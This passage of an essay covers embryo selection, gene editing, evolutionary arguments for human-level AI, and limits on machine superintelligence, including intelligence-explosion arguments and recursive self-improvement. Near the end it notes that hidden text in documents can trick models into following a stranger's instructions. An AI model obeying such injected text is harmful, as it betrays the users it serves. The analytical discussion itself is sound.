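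Others worry about fairness, since IVF and genetic tests are expensive and the scores work best for people of European descent. At present embryo selection offers only a modest advantage, and rich families already buy larger ones through education. A 2018 review by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of school raises IQ by one to five points. But schooling has to start again with every child, whereas children inherit the results of selection, so a small gap could grow over generations. Public funding would reduce the inequality, though it might also put pressure on parents who would rather not select embryos.

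Embryo selection would barely change the population's average IQ. If 1 per cent of parents used it and each child gained 3.2 points, the average would rise by 0.03 points in a generation, which is as much as the Flynn effect added in about five weeks.

### Repeated selection

To get much further, breeders select again and again. Shulman and Bostrom described how laboratories might do this by choosing the best embryos, turning cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combining these to make new embryos. Each round might take months instead of decades, because nobody would have to grow up first. If s is 7.5 points and one embryo in ten is chosen each time, five rounds would add a total of under 65 points.

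In principle, selection has plenty of genetic variation to act on. Suppose a thousand genes affect intelligence, and each has a helpful version and an unhelpful one, equally common and equal in effect. An average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of 2,000, and the standard deviation in the number of helpful copies is √(2,000 × ½ × ½), or about 22. A person with all 2,000 would be 1,000 copies above average, or about 45 standard deviations. No such person has ever lived, because the chance of inheriting every helpful copy is effectively zero.

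Selection can move a trait far beyond its original range. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began breeding maize for high oil content, and in about a hundred generations they raised it from around 5 per cent to around 20. But the calculation that intelligence could rise by 45 standard deviations is not a reliable forecast, because it extends a straight line far beyond the data. Variants that help in ordinary brains might have no effect, or do harm, once thousands of others have changed. Chickens bred for rapid growth often have weak legs and hearts, and comparable damage to a brain would be much worse.

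The scores would also become less reliable with each round. Most of the variants in them are only markers that people tend to inherit together with the variant that has the effect. The two can separate when eggs and sperm form, so after several rounds a laboratory might be selecting markers that no longer predict anything.

The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing the same with human cells is harder. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, made the eggs discard half their chromosomes, and fertilised them. Most stopped developing early, and the embryos that got further had abnormal chromosomes. Even if the method worked, the first child born from repeated selection would have no parents in the usual sense, because its immediate genetic ancestors would never have developed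 beyond embryos. Defenders' point that the child could not otherwise exist does not justify taking a high risk of serious disability.

### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing could in theory reach the same result in one step, by changing an embryo's DNA. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce predicted that embryo screening would lead to gene editing, and that people would use their improved minds to edit themselves further.

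Editing embryos for a large gain in intelligence would be difficult because it would require hundreds of changes. In the Icelandic study, even the strongest single variant explained only 0.10 per cent of the variation in education. Geneticists often don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect, so some edits would do nothing. Others would go wrong. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, only 37 per cent of embryos would come through a hundred edits without serious damage (0.99^100).

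Side effects add to the risk. Pearce suggests that a person given the same genetic change as the "Doogie" mice could edit a second gene to reduce the extra pain it causes. He admits that such corrections soon multiply, because the second edit might need a third to correct it.

Pearce replies to critics that ordinary reproduction is also an "unpoliced genetic experiment" with unforeseeable consequences. The comparison works much better for embryo selection than for editing. People have always reproduced in the ordinary way, so its risks are well known, and natural selection has already removed many of the worst combinations, but nobody knows the risks of making a hundred edits at once. Pearce himself expects proper trials to be hard or impossible, because they would take decades and only identical twins are genetically alike.

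Embryo editing was still far from precise when it led to its only known births. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited a gene called *CCR5* in twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He was trying to copy a natural variant of this well-understood gene, but his edits did not reproduce it exactly and probably did not affect all the girls' cells. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Techniques have improved since then, and in 2025 Peter Visscher and his colleagues calculated that editing a small number of variants could greatly reduce the risk of some common diseases. Intelligence is a much harder target because the variants that influence it have smaller effects.

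Law is another barrier. Many countries ban the editing of embryos that will become children, and Congress has for years stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. In 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Start-ups are still raising money to research it, mainly with the stated aim of preventing disease. If one of them tried to raise intelligence, it would take most of a childhood to learn whether the edits had worked, and longer to learn what else they had changed.

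## What evolution tells us about building a human-level mind

Embryo selection and gene editing start from a brain that natural selection has already produced, but engineers who want to build a mind out of machinery have to find a working design some other way. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that they should expect to succeed. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and he thought intelligent animals show the same about intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without a miracle, and that if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

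"Human-level" here means at least as good as people in virtually every domain that matters. A machine is unlikely to match people exactly, because software already does many things far better than people can.

### Two arguments in one

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) split this reasoning into two arguments. One is the argument from problem difficulty: if blind trial and error found a design for intelligence, such designs cannot be very hard to find, so clever engineers should find one too. Its weak premise is that a problem evolution could solve without extraordinary luck is not extremely difficult for engineers.

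Engineers have some advantages over evolution. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that were hard for evolution but that people managed, because people can plan ahead and work from theory. But evolution had far more time and far larger populations, and no engineer can yet make a machine that grows from a single cell. Confidence in engineers therefore has to rest on something other than this comparison, such as their record so far. Someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could not.

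The other argument is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers using a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly generates varied designs, tests them, and copies the best with small changes. Engineers could find intelligence this way without understanding it. The argument's weak premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution.

Both arguments also assume that human intelligence was not an extraordinary fluke, which we cannot safely infer from the fact that we exist.

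### What every observer would see

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it is probably not extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because nobody would be around to notice a planet where it never evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers exist.

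Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce minds like ours. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces such minds. In both scenarios, every civilisation that looks into its own history will find that intelligence evolved on its planet.

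The comparison works only if the universe is enormous. The observable universe has far too few planets for the hard scenario to produce even one civilisation, so if nothing existed beyond it, our existence would be strong evidence against that scenario. But nobody knows how far the universe extends, and it may be infinite.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for such effects. Shulman and Bostrom explain two rival rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. You are one of these people, and you then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

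Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Suppose a fair coin toss determines which numbered rooms are occupied, and you are in one of them. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it lands tails. Heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number, and finding that it is ten or lower makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

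Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number cancels this advantage.

| | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance of heads after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| With self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

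Suppose the universe contains a million planets with life. If intelligence evolves easily, all of them produce observers, and if it is hard, only one does. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our own evolution favours neither possibility, because all observers in both cases would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. Self-indication multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by a million. With Shulman and Bostrom's figures the factor is 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any evidence biologists could find that intelligence is hard to evolve.

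Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains weight if it implies more observers with evidence like ours. We appeared late in our planet's life and see no aliens. If intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer civilisations would share this evidence, so the assumption does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible.

The conclusion from self-indication still depends very little on biology. Under the same rule, anyone who gave even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many people like themselves would have to become certain of it, which many philosophers find hard to accept. The answers from self-sampling can change with the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. But self-sampling does let the details of evolution count as evidence, and some of those details are not subject to the selection effect.

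### Clever animals outside our ancestry

Observers must find that intelligence evolved at least once, among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that abilities like those of crows appear outside the observers' own ancestry on 1 per cent of inhabited planets like ours or on all of them. Finding such animals on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

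Several lineages provide this kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to great apes in some respects.

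Recent studies of bird brains strengthen this evidence. Birds and mammals do much of their complex thinking with a region called the pallium, which in mammals gives rise to the cerebral cortex. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, crows and parrots match chimpanzees on many tests, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. For a long time, anatomists could have explained this similarity in ability by supposing that birds and mammals inherited the important circuits from their common ancestor, which lived about 324 million years ago.

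By contrast, studies published in *Science* in February 2025 indicate that complex circuits probably arose independently in birds and mammals (Quanta Magazine, *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, 2025). Bastienne Zaremba, one of the researchers, told the magazine that different cell types can form the same circuits. *The Surprisingly Independent Evolution of the Avian Brain* (Leitch, 2025) notes that biologists had expected the pallium to share cell types and connections across species.

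The independence is only partial. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a 2026 paper on vision in birds, explains that birds, reptiles and mammals share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, while their excitatory neurons have diverged. Biologists still dispute which parts of the pallium correspond in different animals, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* points out. Thinking brains seem to have evolved twice from some of the same parts, which suggests that once those parts exist, there is more than one way to assemble them.

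Evolving the components of brains could have been the unlikely step. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from ancient ancestors, and perhaps also some less visible feature that later made large brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that a shared ancestor already had. Even if neurons were hard to evolve, that may matter little to engineers, who can already simulate them fairly well, though the simulations may lack some subtle but important property.

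The gap between these animals and us is more serious. A crow's brain could be like a chess program, excellent at what it does but impossible to extend to everything else. The fact that no other living species has reached the human level is only weak evidence that the step from their level to ours was hard, because the first species to build a technological civilisation may prevent others from following. Humans already occupy that niche and may have helped drive the Neanderthals out of it.

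### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution provides separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took roughly half the Sun's expected lifetime to appear on Earth. He saw no reason for evolution to run on the same timescale as a star. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than that, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier. If it usually takes far longer than planets remain habitable, it appears on only a few planets, and tends to appear late on those. Carter thought this second explanation more likely, and concluded that civilisations are extremely rare.

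He traced the difficulty to a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives a formula for their timing. If *n* hard steps must occur in order within a habitable period T, then on planets where they all succeed, the average time of step number *m* is

m × T ÷ (n + 1)

More recent estimates put Earth's habitable period at 5 to 6 billion years. If that period lasts 5.7 billion years, four hard steps would occur on average at about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years, the last of which is close to the present.

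The formula does not include how hard each step is. To explain why, the economist Robin Hanson gave the example of a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The three hardest would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. But in a typical success, each of the three takes about a quarter to a third of an hour, because attempts that took much longer on any one of them ran out of time. Anyone who hears only about the successes can't tell which of these three locks was hardest. For the same reason, we can't tell from the dates of the steps on Earth whether a hard step usually takes ten billion years or ten trillion.

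The timing of our evolution can limit the number of hard steps. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance that the last one occurs within the first 80 per cent of the habitable period is 0.8^n, which is 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for twenty. Since Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, human intelligence is unlikely to have required dozens of extremely improbable steps. Hard steps also tend to be far apart, so two are unlikely to have occurred in the few million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman thinks there has probably been no more than one since the first primates. But even one would undermine the evolutionary argument if it was improbable enough.

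### Waiting for oxygen

Carter assumed that only hard steps had delayed our arrival. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conditions on Earth delayed it. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's atmospheric oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Earth has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of its history. If so, humans may have evolved late because the air was unsuitable earlier, and there may be no hard steps at all.

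Hard steps should also have happened only once, because something so unlikely would probably not happen twice. Mills and colleagues give several reasons why a likely event might leave only one surviving example. Other examples may have died out, or the first to succeed may have taken all the available space. Plants and algae, for instance, get their energy from structures descended from captured bacteria. An amoeba made a similar capture about 100 million years ago, although biologists long believed that such a capture had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of its kind are known, and if such a small group had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know it had existed. Human-like intelligence could also have evolved more than once among our close relatives.

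Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and Watson defends a version that includes environmental delays. If the necessary waiting periods between steps add up to D, the average time of the last of n steps becomes (n × T + D) ÷ (n + 1). With D at 1.5 billion years and T at 5.7 billion, two or three steps fit Earth's history best, rather than four. Watson's candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the complex cells that make up animals and plants, and the set of traits that separates humans from other animals.

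Only the last of these matters much to someone building a mind, since a computer doesn't need biological steps such as photosynthesis. Watson counts it as unlikely because he sees no reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Low oxygen explains why no such species existed a billion years ago, but not why none existed 200 million years ago. However, a long delay can also come from many ordinary changes that each take time. Neanderthals provide a little evidence against Watson's view. If the ancestor they shared with us had a brain about the size of *Homo heidelbergensis*'s, brains grew afterwards in both lines, so at least the final increase was probably not a unique accident.

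Astronomers may be able to test part of this dispute. Watson predicts that they will almost certainly not find planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres like Earth's, while Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen can build up without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane as well. Either result would be better evidence about the evolution of photosynthesis than about the evolution of brains.

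### The cost of rerunning evolution

Even if evolving intelligence needed no special luck, repeating it on a computer could take far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate by counting neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had about 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10^25.

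The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how much detail matters, ranging from about one operation per second for the simplest models considered to about 10^10 for the most detailed. Replaying a billion years of evolution in one year also means running the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

| | Simplest neurons | Most detailed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 10^25 |
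| Operations per second for each | 1 | 10^10 |
| Speed-up | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Operations per second needed | 10^34 | 10^44 |
| Total operations in one year | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the lower rate as 10^31 operations per second, but their own inputs yield 10^34. The difference affects their forecast. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, a machine would reach 10^31 after about 100 years and 10^34 after about 120.

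AI companies usually report, or outsiders estimate, the total number of operations used to train a model, not the rate. Taking ten years over the replay instead of one would cut the required rate to a tenth but leave the total unchanged. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a language model released in 2025. Even the replay of evolution that needs the least computation would take as much as 600 trillion such training runs. Newer models may have used more, but the replay would still take 600 billion times as much computation as a training run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's.

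Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed to replay evolution. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Animals also often die before they can benefit from a better brain. A program could test designs directly on reasoning and stop each test early. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such changes would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. However, their figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and environment, which could be small for simple puzzles or impossibly large for a realistic planet.

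Forecasters have used estimates like this as a rough upper limit on how much computation human-level AI could need. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes a forecast that combined several such estimates and gave a 50% chance that enough computation for transformative AI would be affordable by about 2052. Based on the evolution estimate alone, the chance did not reach 50% until about 2090.

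Most of the total comes from insects. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, who together had under 10^18 neurons. Simulating that many neurons for the three million years in which human brains tripled in size would take about 10^32 operations with the simplest neuron model, or about 200,000 times as many as training Grok 4 took. Starting from the equivalent of an ape's brain would therefore make the task much smaller, though still enormous.

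### Learning from minds that evolved

Language models write programs, solve mathematical problems and hold conversations after training that takes far less computation than any of these figures. This is strong evidence that engineers don't have to repeat evolution to get many of the abilities it produced. It also supports the argument from problem difficulty more directly than anything in the history of animals, because it shows what engineers can do.

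But the comparison does not measure how much computation it takes to find intelligence from nothing, because these models learn from text that evolved minds wrote. That text contains concepts, methods and arguments that people took thousands of years to develop through cumulative culture. Evolved minds also designed the models. Evolution therefore did some of the missing computation in advance. Nobody knows how much, because efficient design also accounts for some of the difference.

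Because of this help, it also matters less whether human intelligence was a fluke. Even if the chance of it evolving was one in 10^1000, engineers can study working brains and train machines on what those brains have produced. They do not have to rely on a blind search, which would have almost no hope of finding intelligence again.

Systems that learn without human examples are a fairer comparison with evolution. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. No one has yet shown that a machine can learn the full range of human abilities this way, in a world where most problems have no score and a single experiment can take years.

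## How far machine minds could go beyond ours

If engineers build a machine with the full range of human abilities, most of the pressures that kept brains at their present size will not apply to it. The limits that physics and mathematics place on every mind still will, so the machine's ceiling depends on how far those limits lie above the human level. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns a separate question, which is how quickly machines could approach that ceiling.

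### Limits that bind only brains

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1.4 litres, inside a skull | A building, or several |
| Power | 15 to 20 watts | Up to about a gigawatt for the largest data centres |
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres per second | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | Up to a few hundred firings per second | A few billion ticks per second |
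| Copying | Impossible | Minutes |

A gigawatt could power 50 million brains at 20 watts each, but this comparison overstates what machines could do with that power, because a chip uses far more energy than a brain for many tasks.

Copying may matter more than any of the other differences. A language model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A link that carries 100 billion bits per second can copy it in 80 seconds. People pass on what they know mostly by talking. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and his colleagues estimated that speech in many languages carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 6,500 years.

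*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies of one model can pool what they learn by exchanging adjustments to their parameters. Machines could therefore surpass people collectively even if no single machine did. The paper reserves "superintelligence" for a system that beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on one problem with the technology of 2010.

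### Limits that bind every mind

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics requires the lost uncertainty to turn up somewhere else, as heat. The minimum is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 K, so erasing a bit costs at least 2.97 × 10^−21 joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, which could pay for 20 ÷ (2.97 × 10^−21), or about 6.7 × 10^21, erasures every second.

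Brains operate far from that limit. If 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, a generous estimate, the limit allows almost 7 million erasures per signal. Any tighter limit on neurons comes from their need to pump ions and overcome noise.

Chips could also become much more energy-efficient. A common type of AI chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts, so each operation uses enough energy to erase more than 200 million bits at the minimum energy per bit. Even if an operation has to erase 10,000 bits, efficiency could rise more than 20,000-fold. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid most erasure by copying out its answer and then running its steps backwards, although this takes extra time and memory. Cooling the computer in a warm room wouldn't reduce total energy use, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as it saved.

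The speed of light forces a trade-off between a mind's size and its speed. A nerve signal at 100 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine as wide as a small country could therefore be as closely connected as a brain if it thought no faster than one. But light covers only 10 centimetres during one tick of a chip that ticks three billion times per second. A message sent through optical fibre takes about 15,000 ticks to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. The parts of a very large and very fast mind must therefore work alone for periods that are long relative to the speed at which it thinks.

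The time needed to solve some problems also grows too quickly for extra speed to help much. Suppose the best method for a planning problem with n parts takes 2^n steps. A machine a million times faster than a person's computer could handle only about 20 more parts in the same time, because 2^20 is just over a million. Nobody has proved that the best-known problems of this kind are this hard. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that one family of these problems always needs exponentially growing time. Even a correct refutation would not by itself make those problems easy. But a planner rarely needs the perfect answer, and quick methods often find one nearly as good.

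Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, an average of performance over all computable tasks, has a theoretical maximum, which an idealised agent named AIXI attains. AIXI considers every computable account of its surroundings, gives simpler accounts more weight, and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI, so machines can never reach this maximum. According to Genewein and colleagues, programs can approach AIXI as they get more computing power, though crude versions need enormous increases for small gains. There is no reason to think that people are near the maximum.

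### Good's argument and Chalmers's

Knowing that there is room above people doesn't show that anyone will get there. I. J. Good's argument of 1965 was meant to supply the missing step:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
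4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave people far behind.

The third step is more plausible than it may look. If people designed the first such machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it, at least slightly, and the same goes for its successor. This reasoning could fail if people found the first machine by luck, or if that machine was already as good as its kind of hardware allows. But the argument has a larger gap between the third step and the fourth, because a long series of slight improvements is not an explosion.

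Chalmers tried to close that gap in 2010. His argument, which he qualified by setting aside disasters and decisions not to build such machines, runs as follows:

1. There will be machines at the human level.
2. Machines above the human level will follow soon after. Engineers can extend the method that produced the first ones, for instance with more computing power, whereas parents cannot extend the method that produces children.
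3. Machines far above the human level will follow soon after that. He meant machines at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. There will therefore be machines far above the human level.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117 (1.1^50). Chalmers expected larger steps, observing that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

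In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that large returns will last. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was but did not design computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support.

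Thorstad is willing to assume that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours many times over. The usual model is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes eight months, the second four, the third two and so on, intelligence becomes infinite after sixteen months. He compares this with a formula from 1960 that fitted the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion or less.

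### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's main objection is that research becomes less productive as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

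Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that each year computers become 1.5 times as powerful per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and AI programs need only a third as much computation as the year before. Together these multiply useful computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, the number of artificial researchers could grow eighteenfold in about 15 months, whereas the same increase in chip research took more than four decades.

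This answers part of the objection, since a larger research force can make up for harder problems for a while. But Thorstad argues that the easy discoveries are running out no matter who does the research. Many copies of one researcher may also try the same approaches. The estimate of 10 a year assumes that spending keeps growing and that hardware and software keep improving, which are among the points in dispute.

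Shrinking gains don't necessarily imply a ceiling. Suppose each machine designs the next, and the gains in ability are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The total gain eventually exceeds any number, so ability has no ceiling. If the gains shrink faster, as 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a ceiling, because the total never reaches 1.65.

| Generations | Total gain from 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … | Total gain from 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 … |
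|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.550 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.644 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 1.645 |

The slower-shrinking gains add up without limit, because after the first two they fall into groups that each add more than a half: ⅓ and ¼, then the next four, then the next eight, and so on. The faster-shrinking gains never add up to more than about 1.645. Both series look like diminishing returns, and an engineer who had seen only a few generations, with some measurement error, might not be able to tell which one applied.

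The unlimited series would still grow very slowly. Its total does not pass 10 until generation 12,367, which at one generation a year would take longer than the history of farming. Falling research productivity is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion, but weak evidence for a ceiling.

### Bottlenecks and units of measurement

A process can also be held back by one part that doesn't speed up. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes years, however clever the designers are. Transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom, so they cannot shrink much further. These constraints seem likely to slow any intelligence explosion, though the limit on transistor size applies to one way of making computers and, as the calculation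 with Landauer's limit shows, efficiency could still improve a great deal by other means.

His remaining argument is that huge increases in computing power have produced modest increases in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers are 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement.

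Whether improvement is linear depends on the units. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent over many games. With an 800-point lead, the ratio is about a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 rating points every few years, its rating grows linearly, but its scoring ratio against a fixed opponent grows exponentially. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which kind of measure to use.

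Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has since published one, called the "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

### What machines could do by late 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which followed in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026.

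METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present set of tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need many tasks long enough for it to fail, and those are slow and expensive to create. The trend has therefore become hard to measure for the most capable models. It also covers mainly self-contained tasks with clear results, and an exponential rise in their length shows how fast machines are improving but not where they will stop.

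The results in mathematics are more dramatic. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems assembled by Epoch AI, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.

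"Saturated" here means that scores have reached the test's task ceiling, so the test can no longer distinguish a very good mathematical mind from a much better one. The result still counts against the idea that machines would level off near ordinary human ability in mathematics, since few people could solve even one of these problems.

Researchers now have to examine work that has no known answers to check it against. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems generated in 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so errors in those manuscripts are much less likely. The importance of the results is harder to check.

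Today's models still fail at some tasks, and their failures don't follow the human pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews company reports in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but seldom solved complicated debugging problems. An engineer who could do the first could usually do much of the second. Genewein and colleagues add that today's models struggle to keep learning after training and to plan reliably, and that text hidden in a document can trick them into following a stranger's instructions. These gaps show that machines still fall short of surpassing people at nearly everything. They are poor evidence of a ceiling, because earlier gaps like these have narrowed with each generation of models.

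### Whether AI has begun to improve itself

Good's argument was about machines that design machines, and AI companies say this has partly begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says this has not happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures from the companies. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

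These numbers measure activity and opinion more than progress. Writing eight times as much code need not make a model even twice as good. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and his colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that is no reason to think people now judge them more accurately.

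Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. The percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises if each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the absolute rate of further gains by more than 1 per cent, and falls if the increase is smaller.

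"Fizzling" means only that percentage growth slows down, not that growth hits a ceiling. Let efficiency A start at 1 and improve at a rate of A^s, where s is the strength of the feedback. After 1.9 units of time, A is 3.8 if s is 0.5, 6.7 if s is 1, and 400 if s is 1.5. With s at 1.5, A becomes infinite at time 2. No real quantity can do that, so the formula has broken down by then. With s at 0.5, growth is slow but continues for ever.

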